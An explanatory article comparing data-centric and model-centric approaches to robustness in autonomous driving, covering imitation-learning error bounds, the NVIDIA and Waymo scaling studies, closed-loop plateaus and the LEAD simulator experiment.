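# Data-centric and model-centric routes to robustness in autonomous driving and robot navigation

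## What data-centric and model-centric mean for driving and navigation

Autonomous driving is the control of a road vehicle by software. Robot navigation is the same task for a machine on a sidewalk, in a warehouse or across open ground. Most current systems for both contain neural networks, which are functions whose parameters engineers fit to recorded examples. A system is robust to the degree that it keeps working when conditions differ from those in the examples. When it stops working, engineers can change the examples (the data-centric route) or change the network (the model-centric route). Engineers disagree about which route works better.

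### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the older design as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw measurements. A localization layer compares these with a map to work out where the vehicle is. Perception finds objects and estimates their positions and speeds, prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. When a car comes up behind a cyclist, for example, perception places her 30 meters ahead, prediction forecasts that she will swing left around a parked van, planning decides to slow down to leave her room, and control applies the brakes. A delivery robot behind a pedestrian can use the same chain.

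Engineers can test and replace each module separately, but information can be lost between modules. If perception passes on only a box around the cyclist, the later modules can't use the fact that she was looking over her shoulder.

An end-to-end system is trained as a whole, from sensor input to planned path or control command, so that errors in the final path are used to correct even the earliest image processing. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. The term now covers more than the early networks that turned one camera image into one steering angle. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many end-to-end systems keep internal maps, object lists and even safety filters, and that their common feature is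 training organized around the final plan. Many architectural choices therefore remain open in end-to-end systems.

Training usually starts with imitation learning, in which developers record an expert driving and then fit a policy (the function from what the system senses to what it does) that copies the recorded actions.

### The two positions

On the model-centric view, failures come mainly from limits on what the network can represent or compute. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, define the approach as a focus on choosing the model type, architecture and hyperparameters (settings that engineers fix before training). It is best suited to academic benchmarks, where everyone trains on the same dataset and competes to build the best network. It seems to be more a working habit than a doctrine, and much of the writing that names it comes from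 people arguing for the data-centric approach. There is some evidence for it in driving. Guan and colleagues cite ThinkTwice, a study that found driving performance limited by the capacity of the planning decoder, the part of the network that turns an internal description of the scene into a path. Elsewhere in their survey, however, they conclude that performance depends as much on the design of the supervision as on the architecture.

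In the data-centric view, poor robustness comes from poor use of training and deployment data. Andrew Ng, the founder of Landing AI and co-founder of Google Brain, dates the public start of the data-centric movement to a talk he gave on March 24, 2021. That autumn, in *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng*, Ng (2021) described a steel plant whose software recognized 39 types of surface defect with 76% accuracy, against a target of 90%. Several teams spent months trying new architectures and settings without improving the accuracy. One of his engineers worked on the data instead and passed 90% in about two weeks. As an example of a data problem, Ng describes a defect with about 30 examples among roughly 10,000 images, where two labelers had drawn their boxes by different conventions.

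Correcting the labels for that one defect cannot have produced the 14-point gain by itself, because thirty images are only 0.3% of the set and one defect type in 39 can add at most 2.6 points to an average over types. Presumably other labels were inconsistent too. The comparison was also uncontrolled, because different people did the two kinds of work. Still, the example illustrates the data-centric argument well, and others quickly took up that argument. James Zou, who co-hosted a workshop on the subject that December, complained in Stanford HAI's *Data-Centric AI* (2022) that researchers undervalue data work, which he takes to run from the initial choice of data to monitoring after release. Zha (2023), in *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence*, likewise included the data a system receives in use and the maintenance of datasets over time.

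Driving companies had their own version, the data engine. Li, Shao and colleagues (2024) describe Tesla's in *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving*. When a car meets a situation its software handles badly, it saves about a minute of sensor recordings. Analysts or other networks extract the scene's features, many cars then search for similar scenes in the background while driving, and the company retrains the software on what they find. The aim is to cover the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts the intake of Tesla's engine at over 9 billion miles by early 2026. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that covering the long tail fully would take more than 1,000 billion, so Tesla had collected about one percent of that amount. This is one reason Jakubik and colleagues insist that the data-centric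 approach requires more appropriate data, not simply more data.

How widely people in the field hold this view is hard to establish. Li and colleagues, one of whom works at the carmaker BYD, report a "consensus from academia and industry" that data is the key to the present bottleneck. Eighteen months later, Zhou, Chen and Sha (2025), in *A Novel Multi-layer Task-centric and Data Quality Framework for Autonomous Driving*, complained that researchers and practitioners overwhelmingly concentrate on models. Neither group backs its claim with a count. In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed overlapping camera images from a driving dataset, and an object detector trained on the remainder did as well or better. The dataset had only 404 frames from ten scenes, so the result is at most a hint. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) supports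 the middle position, that the bottleneck lies in both model design and training.

### Sorting the interventions

The labels are useful only if they are applied strictly. An intervention is data-centric if it changes the data and keeps the model fixed, and model-centric if it changes the model and keeps the data fixed. Training the same network on ten times as many hours of driving is data-centric, while training a new decoder on the same recordings is model-centric. If a team does both at once and crashes fall by half, nobody can tell which change was responsible. The labels also describe how a failure was fixed, not what caused it, since a larger network might also have fixed a failure that more night driving data removed.

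Some writers are much looser. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, put transfer learning and even architectural pipelines under the data-centric umbrella, which leaves little outside it. Even the strict rule has awkward cases:

- **Loss weighting.** Engineers can make errors on night scenes count double in the training objective, which is model-centric, or draw night scenes twice as often, which is data-centric. On average the two push the network's parameters in the same direction by the same amount. Nothing should hang on the label here.
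- **Augmentation.** Adding altered copies of examples is data-centric, and MIT CSAIL's *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI* lists it as such, as a way to encode prior knowledge. But a designer could often build the same knowledge into the network: mirrored street scenes teach a left-right symmetry that an architecture can also impose. ChauffeurNet, an early imitation-learned planner, combined artificial disturbances of the car's path with extra terms in the training objective, and so falls on both sides.
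- **On-policy collection.** Gathering data from situations the trained system itself gets into is data-centric, because the network stays as it was. The network decides where the car ends up, however, and a different network would bring home a different dataset. "Same data, new architecture" is then no longer strictly possible.
- **World models.** These are networks that predict how a scene will unfold. Xu and colleagues treat them as data engines when they generate training scenes, and as part of the learning strategy when they help to plan.

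Adding a sensor is worse still, since it changes the recordings, the network's inputs and the hardware together.

Some failures have causes outside both the data and the model. The designers may have specified the wrong behavior, which the system then carries out correctly. Snow may cover a camera. The company may have let the car run outside its operating domain, the roads and weather in which it is fit to run, or the person supervising it may be looking at a phone. Companies make different choices about sensors, operating domain and supervision. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Waymo's cars in Austin in 2025 used cameras, lidar and radar inside a mapped boundary that the company widened in stages, while Tesla's used only cameras, with a safety driver in the passenger seat and remote monitoring. Tesla argues that enough data makes up for the missing sensors, so this third group of causes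 overlaps with the dispute between the two routes. Vehicle recalls are one place to look for such causes.

### Distribution shift

A robust system must withstand distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was trained on and those it encounters in use. Adhikarla and colleagues name several kinds, which the examples in the table illustrate.

| Kind | What differs from training | On the road | For a robot |
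|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs; the right response to it is the same | Trained by day, driven at night | Trained on dull concrete, sent across a polished floor |
| Label shift | How often each response is the right one | Trained on open highways, moved to streets that demand constant braking | Trained in empty corridors, moved to a hospital at visiting time |
| Concept shift | The right response to the same input | A right turn on red, legal in one city and banned in the next | A site that switches from keep-right to keep-left |
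| Subgroup shift | The mix inside one category | Pedestrians, many now in wheelchairs | Doors, now mostly glass |
| Adversarial shift | Inputs that someone altered to cause an error | Stickers on a stop sign | A printed pattern on a wall |
| Unseen shift | Inputs of a kind absent from training | An overturned truck | A first escalator |

More data helps with some of these more than others. For a system trained by day, the obvious remedy is to add recordings made at night. But pooling recordings from the two cities does not fix concept shift, because the network then gets two contradictory answers for the same picture of a red light. It needs another input that identifies the city. Early imitation learning had the same kind of problem at every junction, where one view can call for a left turn, a right turn or neither. Guan and colleagues describe the fix, conditional imitation learning, which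 feeds the navigation command to the network. Under the sorting rule this is a model-centric change, and adding unlabeled turns to the training data, however many, would not have solved the problem.

### Why copying fails in closed loop

A policy can cause covariate shift through its own actions, even when the weather and city stay the same. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions are carried out, so each error changes the inputs it receives next. An open-loop test doesn't produce this shift because it only compares the policy's predicted actions with recorded ones.

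Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a drive lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and let e be the learner's average rate of disagreement with the expert in situations the expert visited. Until its first mistake, the learner is where the expert would have been, so e applies, and the chance of a mistake somewhere in the drive is at most eT. After that mistake, the learner may be in a place the recordings never covered, where e no longer limits its error rate. In the worst case, it receives the full penalty on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by this worst-case total gives an expected extra penalty of at most eT².

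Take e = 0.001 and T = 100, which is 20 seconds at five decisions a second. Then eT is 0.1 and eT² is 10, out of a possible 100. The ceiling is attainable: if all the disagreement falls on the first step, one drive in ten goes wrong immediately and loses everything. Errors spread evenly do less harm. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a case in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, having always seen the correct previous item in training. Its expected number of mistakes is

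T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)) / (4e) + 1/2,

which comes to about 4.7 with these numbers. An open-loop test of the same learner would find 0.1. About nine runs in ten contain no mistake at all, and the others average some fifty.

The 2011 paper's remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert drives first, and the learner trains on the recordings. Then the learner drives, and the expert labels each situation it encountered with the correct action. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, including the new labels, and the cycle repeats. The extra cost of the best resulting policy is at most ueT plus a constant, where u is the most a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the growing term is 0.1, compared with 10 for plain copying. For a drive twice as long, the figures are 0.2 and 40.

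That better bound has conditions, and they matter for driving.

- The expert must be able to recover. If it can undo a mistake within a few steps, u stays small. If one wrong action puts the car under a truck, u approaches T and the bound is back to eT², so the guarantee is weakest for crashes.
- Someone must label the learner's situations, over a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT.
- The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, or another training method with a comparable guarantee. Deep networks generally lack one.
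- The e in the new bound is the error of the best single policy over all the situations collected, including the messy ones. Setting 0.1 against 10 assumes that the network can copy the expert as well when half off the road as when centered in its lane.

This last condition concerns capacity, so the best-known data-centric remedy has a model-centric assumption inside it.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track with no barriers. They kept the same simple linear controller and changed only whose driving produced the situations in the training data. More laps by the human expert did not reduce falls off the track, since the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where 85.5% of characters were correct with DAgger and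 83.6% without it. A smaller gain is expected there if feedback causes the failures, because the learner's earlier output is only a small part of its next input.

In a later paper, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra count the demonstrations needed instead of taking e as given. They show that plain copying can also achieve linear growth when it trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes giving a low probability to the expert's actual choice. The result requires a consistent expert, one policy shared across all time steps, and a class of policies able to represent that expert. Under those assumptions, on-policy data does not generally improve the bound. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, their copied policies did not get worse as the horizon grew. For experts whose choices vary, as human drivers' do, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes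 are recoverable.

The kart experiment is consistent with this. A linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image almost certainly cannot reproduce a human driver, so that controller did not meet Foster and colleagues' assumptions, and it needed data from its own mistakes. A network with more capacity might have needed less of that data.

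## Driving hours against network size: the NVIDIA and Waymo scaling studies

Engineers can measure how far a larger network can substitute for more data by training networks of several sizes on different amounts of driving data. They then fit a scaling law, a formula for how error falls as data, network size or computation grows. At NVIDIA, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, mostly kept a small network fixed and added hours of driving data. At Waymo, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, increased network size and data together. Both teams found that larger networks and more data improve how well networks copy human drivers, but they disagree about whether better copying leads to better driving.

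### What 8,192 hours buy a small network

The NVIDIA network outputs a path for the next three seconds, given a front-camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, and the next maneuver on the route. A ResNet-18, a standard image network with 11.2 million parameters, encodes the image, and another 7.2 million parameters turn that encoding into a path. Naumann and colleagues trained the network by imitation on ten datasets, ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. Each dataset is twice the size of the one before and contains all the smaller ones. The largest covers more than 400,000 km in over ten countries.

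To test on unfamiliar roads, the study divided the map into cells about 50 meters across, linked any two drives that shared a cell, and put each linked group entirely into training, validation or testing. The mix of road types, light and weather stayed about the same at every dataset size. The study therefore measures how more driving data of the same kind affects performance on new streets. It does not test robustness to new conditions.

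The main measure is open-loop: the distance between where the network predicts the car will be after three seconds and where the human driver actually took it. Naumann and colleagues scaled this error so that its highest value, at 16 hours, equals 1, and fitted the formula

error = 0.543 + 1.358·x^(−0.396),

where x is the number of hours. Each doubling of x cuts the second term by 24% and leaves the 0.543 alone. At 16 hours the second term is 0.453. At 8,192 hours it is down to 0.038, for a total of 0.581, which corresponds to 0.912 meters.

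To lower that total by another 1%, to 0.5755, the second term has to fall to 0.0325. Solving for x gives about 12,400 hours, some 4,000 more than the team had. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 3% gain would take about 29,000 extra hours and a 5% gain about 273,000. The rounded coefficients above give 289,000 for the 5% gain, because that figure is sensitive to rounding. A 6% gain would take millions of hours. The most that can still be gained is about six centimeters, and no amount of driving would produce a 7% gain, because the second term is now 0.038, only 6.6% of the 0.581 total.

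Even these estimates of the driving hours needed may be too low. When the team fitted the same formula to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that the network would need only 4,793 hours to reach the error it actually reached at 8,192. The last measured step is weak evidence in the other direction, since going from 4,096 to 8,192 hours cut the error by 2.6%, compared with 2.0% on the final curve.

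The team then replaced the ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million parameters, with a ResNet-50, which has 24.3 million, and kept the data and the path-planning component the same. The larger network needed only about 3,000 hours of driving data to match the ResNet-18's performance with 8,192. It needed about 2,600 hours for turns and about 1,800 for lane changes. These figures are interpolated between dataset sizes. A ResNet-50 also has more layers and a different kind of building block, so capacity was not the only thing that changed. Still, the change was purely model-centric, and on this measure it reduced the driving data needed by about 5,000 hours.

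### What the floor may contain

The bigger network's success suggests that limited capacity partly explains the 0.543, but other factors likely contribute. A single image cannot show whether the driver is in a hurry or about to brake for a reason outside the frame. The team also left out the car's past motion, because networks tend to rely on it instead of on the view of the road. They derived the maneuver labels automatically, and these labels are less accurate in sharp turns.

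Adding cameras facing left and right hardly changed the overall error on datasets of up to 1,024 hours, but on the 512-hour dataset it improved lane changes and turns by 4–5%. Lane keeping makes up 91.8% of the data, so changes in the other 8.2% have little effect on the overall average.

Undertraining could also explain some of the flattening. To save computation, the team made fewer passes over larger datasets: 20 over the 16-hour set, four over the 4,096-hour set and two over the 8,192-hour set. The last two both come to 16,384 hours of material, so the final doubling of the dataset added new driving data but no additional training.

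The estimated floor also changes with the number of datasets used in the fit. The first seven give 0.77 meters, the first eight give 0.81, and all ten give about 0.85 when converted back to meters. With the eight-dataset floor, the possible gain beyond 8,192 hours would be 11%, not 6.6%.

### Dividing a budget between network and data

Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of human driving, over fifty times NVIDIA's total, to train 84 transformers with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters. Waymo's perception system supplies the networks with the positions of road users, road lines and traffic-light states over the past five seconds, but no images. The networks use this input to predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once, step by step, much as a language model predicts words.

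The team wrote the loss (here the cross-entropy, another name for the logarithmic loss) as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and the other letters are constants that depend on the task. A/N^α is the loss due to the network's limited size, and it would vanish in an infinitely large network. B/D^β is the loss due to limited data, and it would vanish with endless examples. E is what would remain in either case, ideally just the unpredictability of human drivers. When A/N^α is much the larger of the two shrinking terms, collecting more driving is a waste of money. When B/D^β is much larger, the waste lies in a bigger network.

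In this formula, E and A/N^α add up to a single constant when N is fixed, so NVIDIA's ResNet-18 curve could not show how much each contributes to its floor, however much data was used. The ResNet-50 result helps less than it seems to, because two explanations are consistent with the larger network matching the ResNet-18's best error, 0.581, at 3,000 hours. If a bigger network lowers only the constant, as in Waymo's formula, the ResNet-50 would need a floor of about 0.524, and the greatest possible gain over the ResNet-18's best result would rise from 6.6% to about 10%. If both networks have the same floor and the bigger one approaches it sooner, the multiplier falls from 1.358 to 0.91 and the greatest possible gain stays at 6.6%. Naumann and colleagues report that the larger network improves faster at the large end of the data, which fits the lower floor better.

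Baniodeh and colleagues fixed seven compute budgets. Within each budget, they trained small networks on many examples and large networks on fewer, then found the size with the lowest loss. The best number of parameters, N, grew as compute to the power 0.63 ± 0.08, and the best number of examples, D, grew as compute to the power 0.44 ± 0.06. With ten times the compute, the best network would therefore have about 4.3 times the parameters (10^0.63) and train on about 2.75 times the examples (10^0.44).

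The exponents also hint at how the avoidable loss divides. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so at the best balance a 1% increase in N must help exactly as much as a 1% increase in D. That requires

αA/N^α = βB/D^β,

and it makes the best N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)), where C is compute. The ratio of β to α is then 0.63/0.44, or about 1.4, and the size term is about 1.4 times the data term. On a well-balanced budget, nearly 60% of the avoidable loss comes from limited size and a little over 40% from limited data. With the stated margins, the first share could lie anywhere from 52% to 65%. Neither camp gets much comfort from that.

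However, D counts training examples, not hours on the road. Each example is a 16-second window of driving, the windows start 1.5 seconds apart, and Waymo varied D by training for longer or shorter. Even a short run could draw windows from anywhere in the 447,000 hours, whereas NVIDIA's 16-hour dataset contained only the streets and weather recorded in those 16 hours. Waymo's exponent therefore describes the gain from training on more examples from an already varied collection. It doesn't measure the gain from making the collection more varied, which a company would need to know when deciding whether to send out more cars.

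At equal compute, the best motion network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is because so much driving is uneventful. Their loss, too, flattens toward a constant, E, as compute grows. They list the size of the dataset, the overlap between examples and the limited scene description from perception as the most likely causes, and don't assume that human unpredictability explains it. Treating E as "irreducible" would therefore rule out richer inputs too early.

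*STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scaled Waymo's perception network from 25 million to 483 million parameters and trained on up to about 50 million examples. Its results complicate the additive formula, in which a larger network brings the same benefit at every dataset size. In STELLAR, the benefit was greatest on small datasets and shrank as data grew, roughly the reverse of NVIDIA's pattern. For a given compute budget, a smaller network on the largest dataset always beat a larger network on a smaller one, so even the best STELLAR networks may have had too little data. The paper attributes the flattening of its performance curves as the network grew to parts of the system that the team did not enlarge.

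Extrapolation worked somewhat better in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, a 2026 study of networks that generate driving video. The study fitted its scaling laws on models of up to 1.1 billion parameters and then trained one with 9 billion. It reports a prediction error of 3.6%, again on the optimistic side, and training at that size required a changed learning-rate schedule. A low loss on video is also weak evidence of how well a model would steer.

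### Better copying and better driving

All of these results concern copying. Because errors can compound once a network drives, both teams also ran closed-loop tests.

| | Naumann and colleagues | Baniodeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Camera images, no past frames | Road users, road lines and traffic lights over the past 5 seconds |
| Output | One path, which a rule-based controller follows | 128 sampled paths, from which a formula picks a typical one with suitable progress |
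| Simulator | Rendered images of two highway scenes with little traffic | 30-second scenarios with replayed and learned road users |
| Failure | Leaving the drivable area | A collision, or much more or much less progress than the human driver |
| What grew | Hours of driving; separately, the image encoder and the planning part | Parameters, examples and compute together |
| Result | Distance between failures levelled off near 1 km after 256 hours | Failures kept falling as compute grew |

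One kilometer is 36 seconds of driving at 100 km/h, which is a poor result for a task that is mostly staying in lane.

Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents the company's result as confirmation that more data and compute can improve its vehicles. Baniodeh and colleagues go further and suggest that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They argue that earlier studies found otherwise because they compared models with different architectures, sizes and training objectives. That may be true of those studies, but it cannot explain NVIDIA's plateau, because Naumann and colleagues also held the design fixed and changed only the hours.

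Limited network capacity does not explain the plateau in driving performance well either. According to the fitted formula, the NVIDIA network's open-loop error fell by a further 16% between 256 and 8,192 hours, so the network was still getting better at imitation while its driving did not improve. The plateau remained when the team tried the ResNet-50 encoder, and when they kept the ResNet-18 and widened the planning part from 256 to 512 and 1,024 units.

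The input is a better candidate explanation. The NVIDIA network learned from real camera images and then had to drive in rendered ones. This covariate shift did not affect Waymo's networks, which receive no images. Altering the images to bring the two kinds closer did not help, although the alterations may have been too weak. But a plateau can also appear without images. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained an imitation policy on object positions and map data from Waymo's public dataset. Its closed-loop performance approached a plateau after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or only 50 hours of driving.

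The definition of failure probably matters more. Two of Waymo's three conditions penalize the car for making more or less progress than the human did, which comes close to measuring imitation again. Leaving the road counts as a failure only if it leads to a collision or spoils the car's progress. Baniodeh and colleagues give no separate trend for collisions, so the fall in total failures doesn't establish that bigger networks collide less often. They also tuned each network's assertiveness on the same scenarios used for the final count, but they adjusted only one setting, so this can't have inflated the results much.

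A third study found continued scaling on some measures and diminishing returns on others. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used some 30,000 hours of driving data from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, cut into 4 million demonstrations. In open loop, each doubling of the data lowered the error by about 12%, with no sign of levelling off. For closed-loop tests, they rebuilt 100 recorded scenes as simulations. Scores for navigation and efficiency climbed steadily with more data, while scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first and then slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, roughly 1,500 to 5,000 hours. Naumann and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for their plateau, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues cite it for a power law in both kinds of test. In the current text of their paper, Zheng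 and colleagues reject the power law for closed loop.

The two companies' results are therefore compatible, but neither supports a general claim about closed-loop scaling. Waymo showed that scaling everything together reduces the combined total of collisions and departures from human progress. NVIDIA showed that adding driving hours alone did not enable one simple network to stay on two simulated highways.

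### What moves the plateau

If the NVIDIA car left the road because its training data contained too few recoveries, then examples of recovery should help where more hours of ordinary driving did not. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), at Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, tested something close to this in the driving simulator CARLA in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* Their expert driver stays so close to the center of the lane that a network trained on its recordings rarely sees the car out of position. During training, they shifted and rotated the network's internal top-down map by up to 0.75 meters and 22.5 degrees and adjusted the correct path to match. This augmentation raised the share of test routes completed successfully from 33.6% to 57.4% and cut the rate of leaving the lane or hitting fixed objects by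 a factor of almost six. The open-loop error fell only from 1.47 to 1.43 meters.

The same paper reports an equally strong model-centric result. The planner originally read the top-down map as a 100 by 100 grid. Holtz and colleagues masked the outer edges and merged the rest into 25 by 15 patches, which left the planner fewer irrelevant details to rely on. The success rate rose from 36.4% to 57.4%, again with almost no change in open-loop error, so anyone judging by that error would have rejected both changes. The two gains end at the same figure because both comparisons share the same final system.

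Holtz and colleagues also asked whether a planner's design affects how much it improves with more data. They compared a point estimator, which outputs one path, with a diffusion planner, which starts from random noise and refines it into a path. If some drivers would pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a point estimator can average the two paths and aim at the obstacle, while a diffusion planner can output a path on one side. The team trained both on five datasets, each about twice the size of the last. The point estimator did slightly better on the small datasets, but its improvement slowed after about 8,000 scenes, while the diffusion planner kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset.

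That is the clearest evidence in this group of studies that data and architecture interact, because the value of the later scenes depended on the planner's ability to use them. It may also explain part of the Waymo result, since Waymo's planner also samples from many possible futures. It explains less of NVIDIA's result, because an empty highway presents few left-or-right choices.

Another option is to change how the policy learns. Jeon and colleagues trained a second policy by reinforcement learning, so it learned from the results of its own actions in the simulator. With at most 10,000 scenes, it had far fewer collisions and road departures than the imitation policy ever achieved. *DriveMLP* (2026) similarly reports that a small planner trained in closed loop was more data-efficient and more resistant to disturbed actions than leading open-loop imitation methods. Reinforcement learning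 introduces both on-policy data and a new training objective, so these results don't favor the data-centric or the model-centric route, but they do weaken the idea that plateaus occur because networks are too small.

Too much imitation training can even make driving worse. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and tests it in scenes rebuilt from recordings. A longer run of offline imitation gave the lowest open-loop error among the related variants but also added the most at-fault failures. Its effect on the overall score was too small to distinguish from noise, but removing one block of additional imitation samples raised the score by a measurable 0.033. Some of the failures may be artifacts of the test, because the other cars replay their recorded paths without reacting and will run into a car that is slow to set off.

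A policy can get better closed-loop scores without responding to the right things. Jeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict where nearby vehicles were about to go from the networks' internal states. With more data, the networks got better at ignoring irrelevant vehicles. But in near-collisions, the signal for the dangerous vehicle often appeared too late to help. The policies also drove worse when the researchers removed random vehicles from the scene, which should make driving easier.

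### Which hours

NVIDIA's figure of 273,000 hours for a 5% improvement assumes that new data resembles the data already collected. Zheng and colleagues instead kept the total amount of data constant and changed the mix. They increased the number of demonstrations of one rare maneuver, joining a highway from a side road, from 643 to 1,485, which adds about six hours at the average demonstration length. The open-loop error on that maneuver fell by 17%. For a second rare maneuver, going from about 5,000 to 22,000 demonstrations cut the error by 33%. These results aren't directly comparable with NVIDIA's figure, because each gain covers only one maneuver and the dataset had fewer examples of other kinds of driving. But they do suggest that hours are a poor unit for planning data collection.

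Dimlioglu, who had worked on the NVIDIA scaling study, and colleagues turned this into a method in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026). They divide the available recordings into domains, fit a separate scaling law to each, and repeatedly add data from the domain with the largest predicted improvement. Their planner outscored those trained with other selection methods while using up to 80% less data. The score combines several measures of compliance with driving rules, so the method can select data to improve more than how closely the planner matches a human's path.

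Baniodeh and colleagues also looked for cheaper training data. They trained networks only on the movements of other road users and then tested them on Waymo's own car. Ten miles of observing another vehicle improved the network about as much as two or three miles of demonstration by Waymo's drivers. Waymo's own cars recorded all the observations, on the same streets as the demonstrations, so footage from elsewhere may be less useful.

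Label quality can matter as much as the amount of driving data. Pretraining a 96-million-parameter STELLAR network on the 50 million examples, most of them labeled by another network, raised its detection score on Waymo's public benchmark from 66.8 to 71.5. Further training on only 600,000 human-labeled segments raised it to 75.7. Li and colleagues suspect that their data curves flattened because of errors in the automatic labels and because most driving is so similar.

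## Better demonstrations against a changed network: the LEAD experiment in simulation

A correct label can be impossible to learn from. If a driver brakes for a child whom the camera cannot yet see, the recording pairs a picture of an empty road with a hard stop. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) removed many such pairs from training data made in the CARLA simulator, then changed the network trained on it. Both changes started from the same baseline, so the experiment comes closer than most to separating the effects of the data from those of the model.

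### An expert that knows too much

Most CARLA researchers collect driving demonstrations from a program they write, called the expert, rather than from human drivers. The expert drives with access to the simulator's true state, meaning the exact position, size and speed of everything nearby. The researchers then train a student network to copy the expert's actions from camera images and other sensor data. Researchers call this Learning by Cheating.

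The old demonstrations came from an expert called PDM-Lite, which *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes. PDM-Lite plans a dense path along the route and forecasts other road users' movements over the next two seconds, assuming they keep their present steering and throttle. It then picks a speed to suit the vehicle ahead and simulates its own motion at that speed. If its outline would overlap another vehicle's, it sets the speed to zero.

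A student cannot match PDM-Lite in three respects. PDM-Lite reacts to road users who are hidden behind parked vans or outside the camera's view. It receives the exact speeds of other cars, so it can safely take gaps that leave almost no margin. It also has the full route, while the student gets only a target point, the next in a series of map coordinates that can be 200 meters apart. Nguyen and colleagues call these mismatches visibility, uncertainty and intent asymmetry.

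Zimmerlin and colleagues had already found signs that the first one matters. By default, PDM-Lite slows down early for a pedestrian about to step out from behind a parked vehicle. They adjusted it to brake later and more sharply, so that it stopped about four meters from a pedestrian in plain view. Students trained on the adjusted driving hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, although PDM-Lite's own collision rate did not change.

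Nguyen and colleagues rewrote much more of the expert. Their version, also called LEAD, ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, adjusting for weather and time of day. It never drives faster than the posted limit or the surrounding traffic, whichever is lower, because the student has no speed-limit input. It brakes for nearby visible hazards without waiting to predict a collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming cars as larger than they are when it turns across their path. The team then recorded about 40 hours of driving, as much as before, with the same map coverage.

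### How CARLA scores a drive

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines a route's driving score as the percentage completed multiplied by an infraction penalty. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues used, the penalty starts at 1, and every collision, red-light violation or other infraction multiplies it by a factor below 1. They tested on Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about two kilometers, and Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 meters, each with one staged hazard.

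This score depends heavily on route length, so the same driving can look poor on one benchmark and excellent on another. If a car commits one infraction per kilometer and each infraction multiplies the score by 0.7, the car scores 49 on a two-kilometer route with two infractions. On 150-meter routes, it commits an infraction on only about 15 routes in 100 and averages 95.5.

Multiplying penalties also means that a car on a long route can sometimes score higher by stopping early than by driving on. CARLA's organizers changed their leaderboard to a linear penalty for this reason.

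### The four scores

The baseline student was TransFuser++, or TFv5, which combines camera images with lidar. The table gives the average and spread of the driving scores of three networks trained with different random seeds.

| Demonstrations | Network | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | TFv5 | 22.51 ± 4.42 | 83.56 ± 0.32 |
| LEAD | TFv5 | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |
| LEAD | Recurrent refinement stage removed | 40.70 ± 2.86 | 87.26 ± 0.47 |
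| LEAD | Recurrent stage removed, three target points | 42.13 ± 0.75 | 89.29 ± 0.45 |

The change from the first row to the second is purely data-centric, and the student improved although its expert teacher did not. Both experts score 73 on Longest6 v2, and on Bench2Drive PDM-Lite scores 97.0 and LEAD scores 96.8.

The new demonstrations accounted for 11.5 of the 19.6 points gained on Longest6 v2 (59%) and 1.4 of the 5.7 points gained on Bench2Drive (24%). Even within this one experiment, whether the data or the network contributed more depended on the benchmark. The type of driving may explain the difference. Longest6 v2 mostly tests ordinary driving in dense traffic, while many Bench2Drive routes require the car to change lanes around an obstacle, where a clearer indication of the route should help most.

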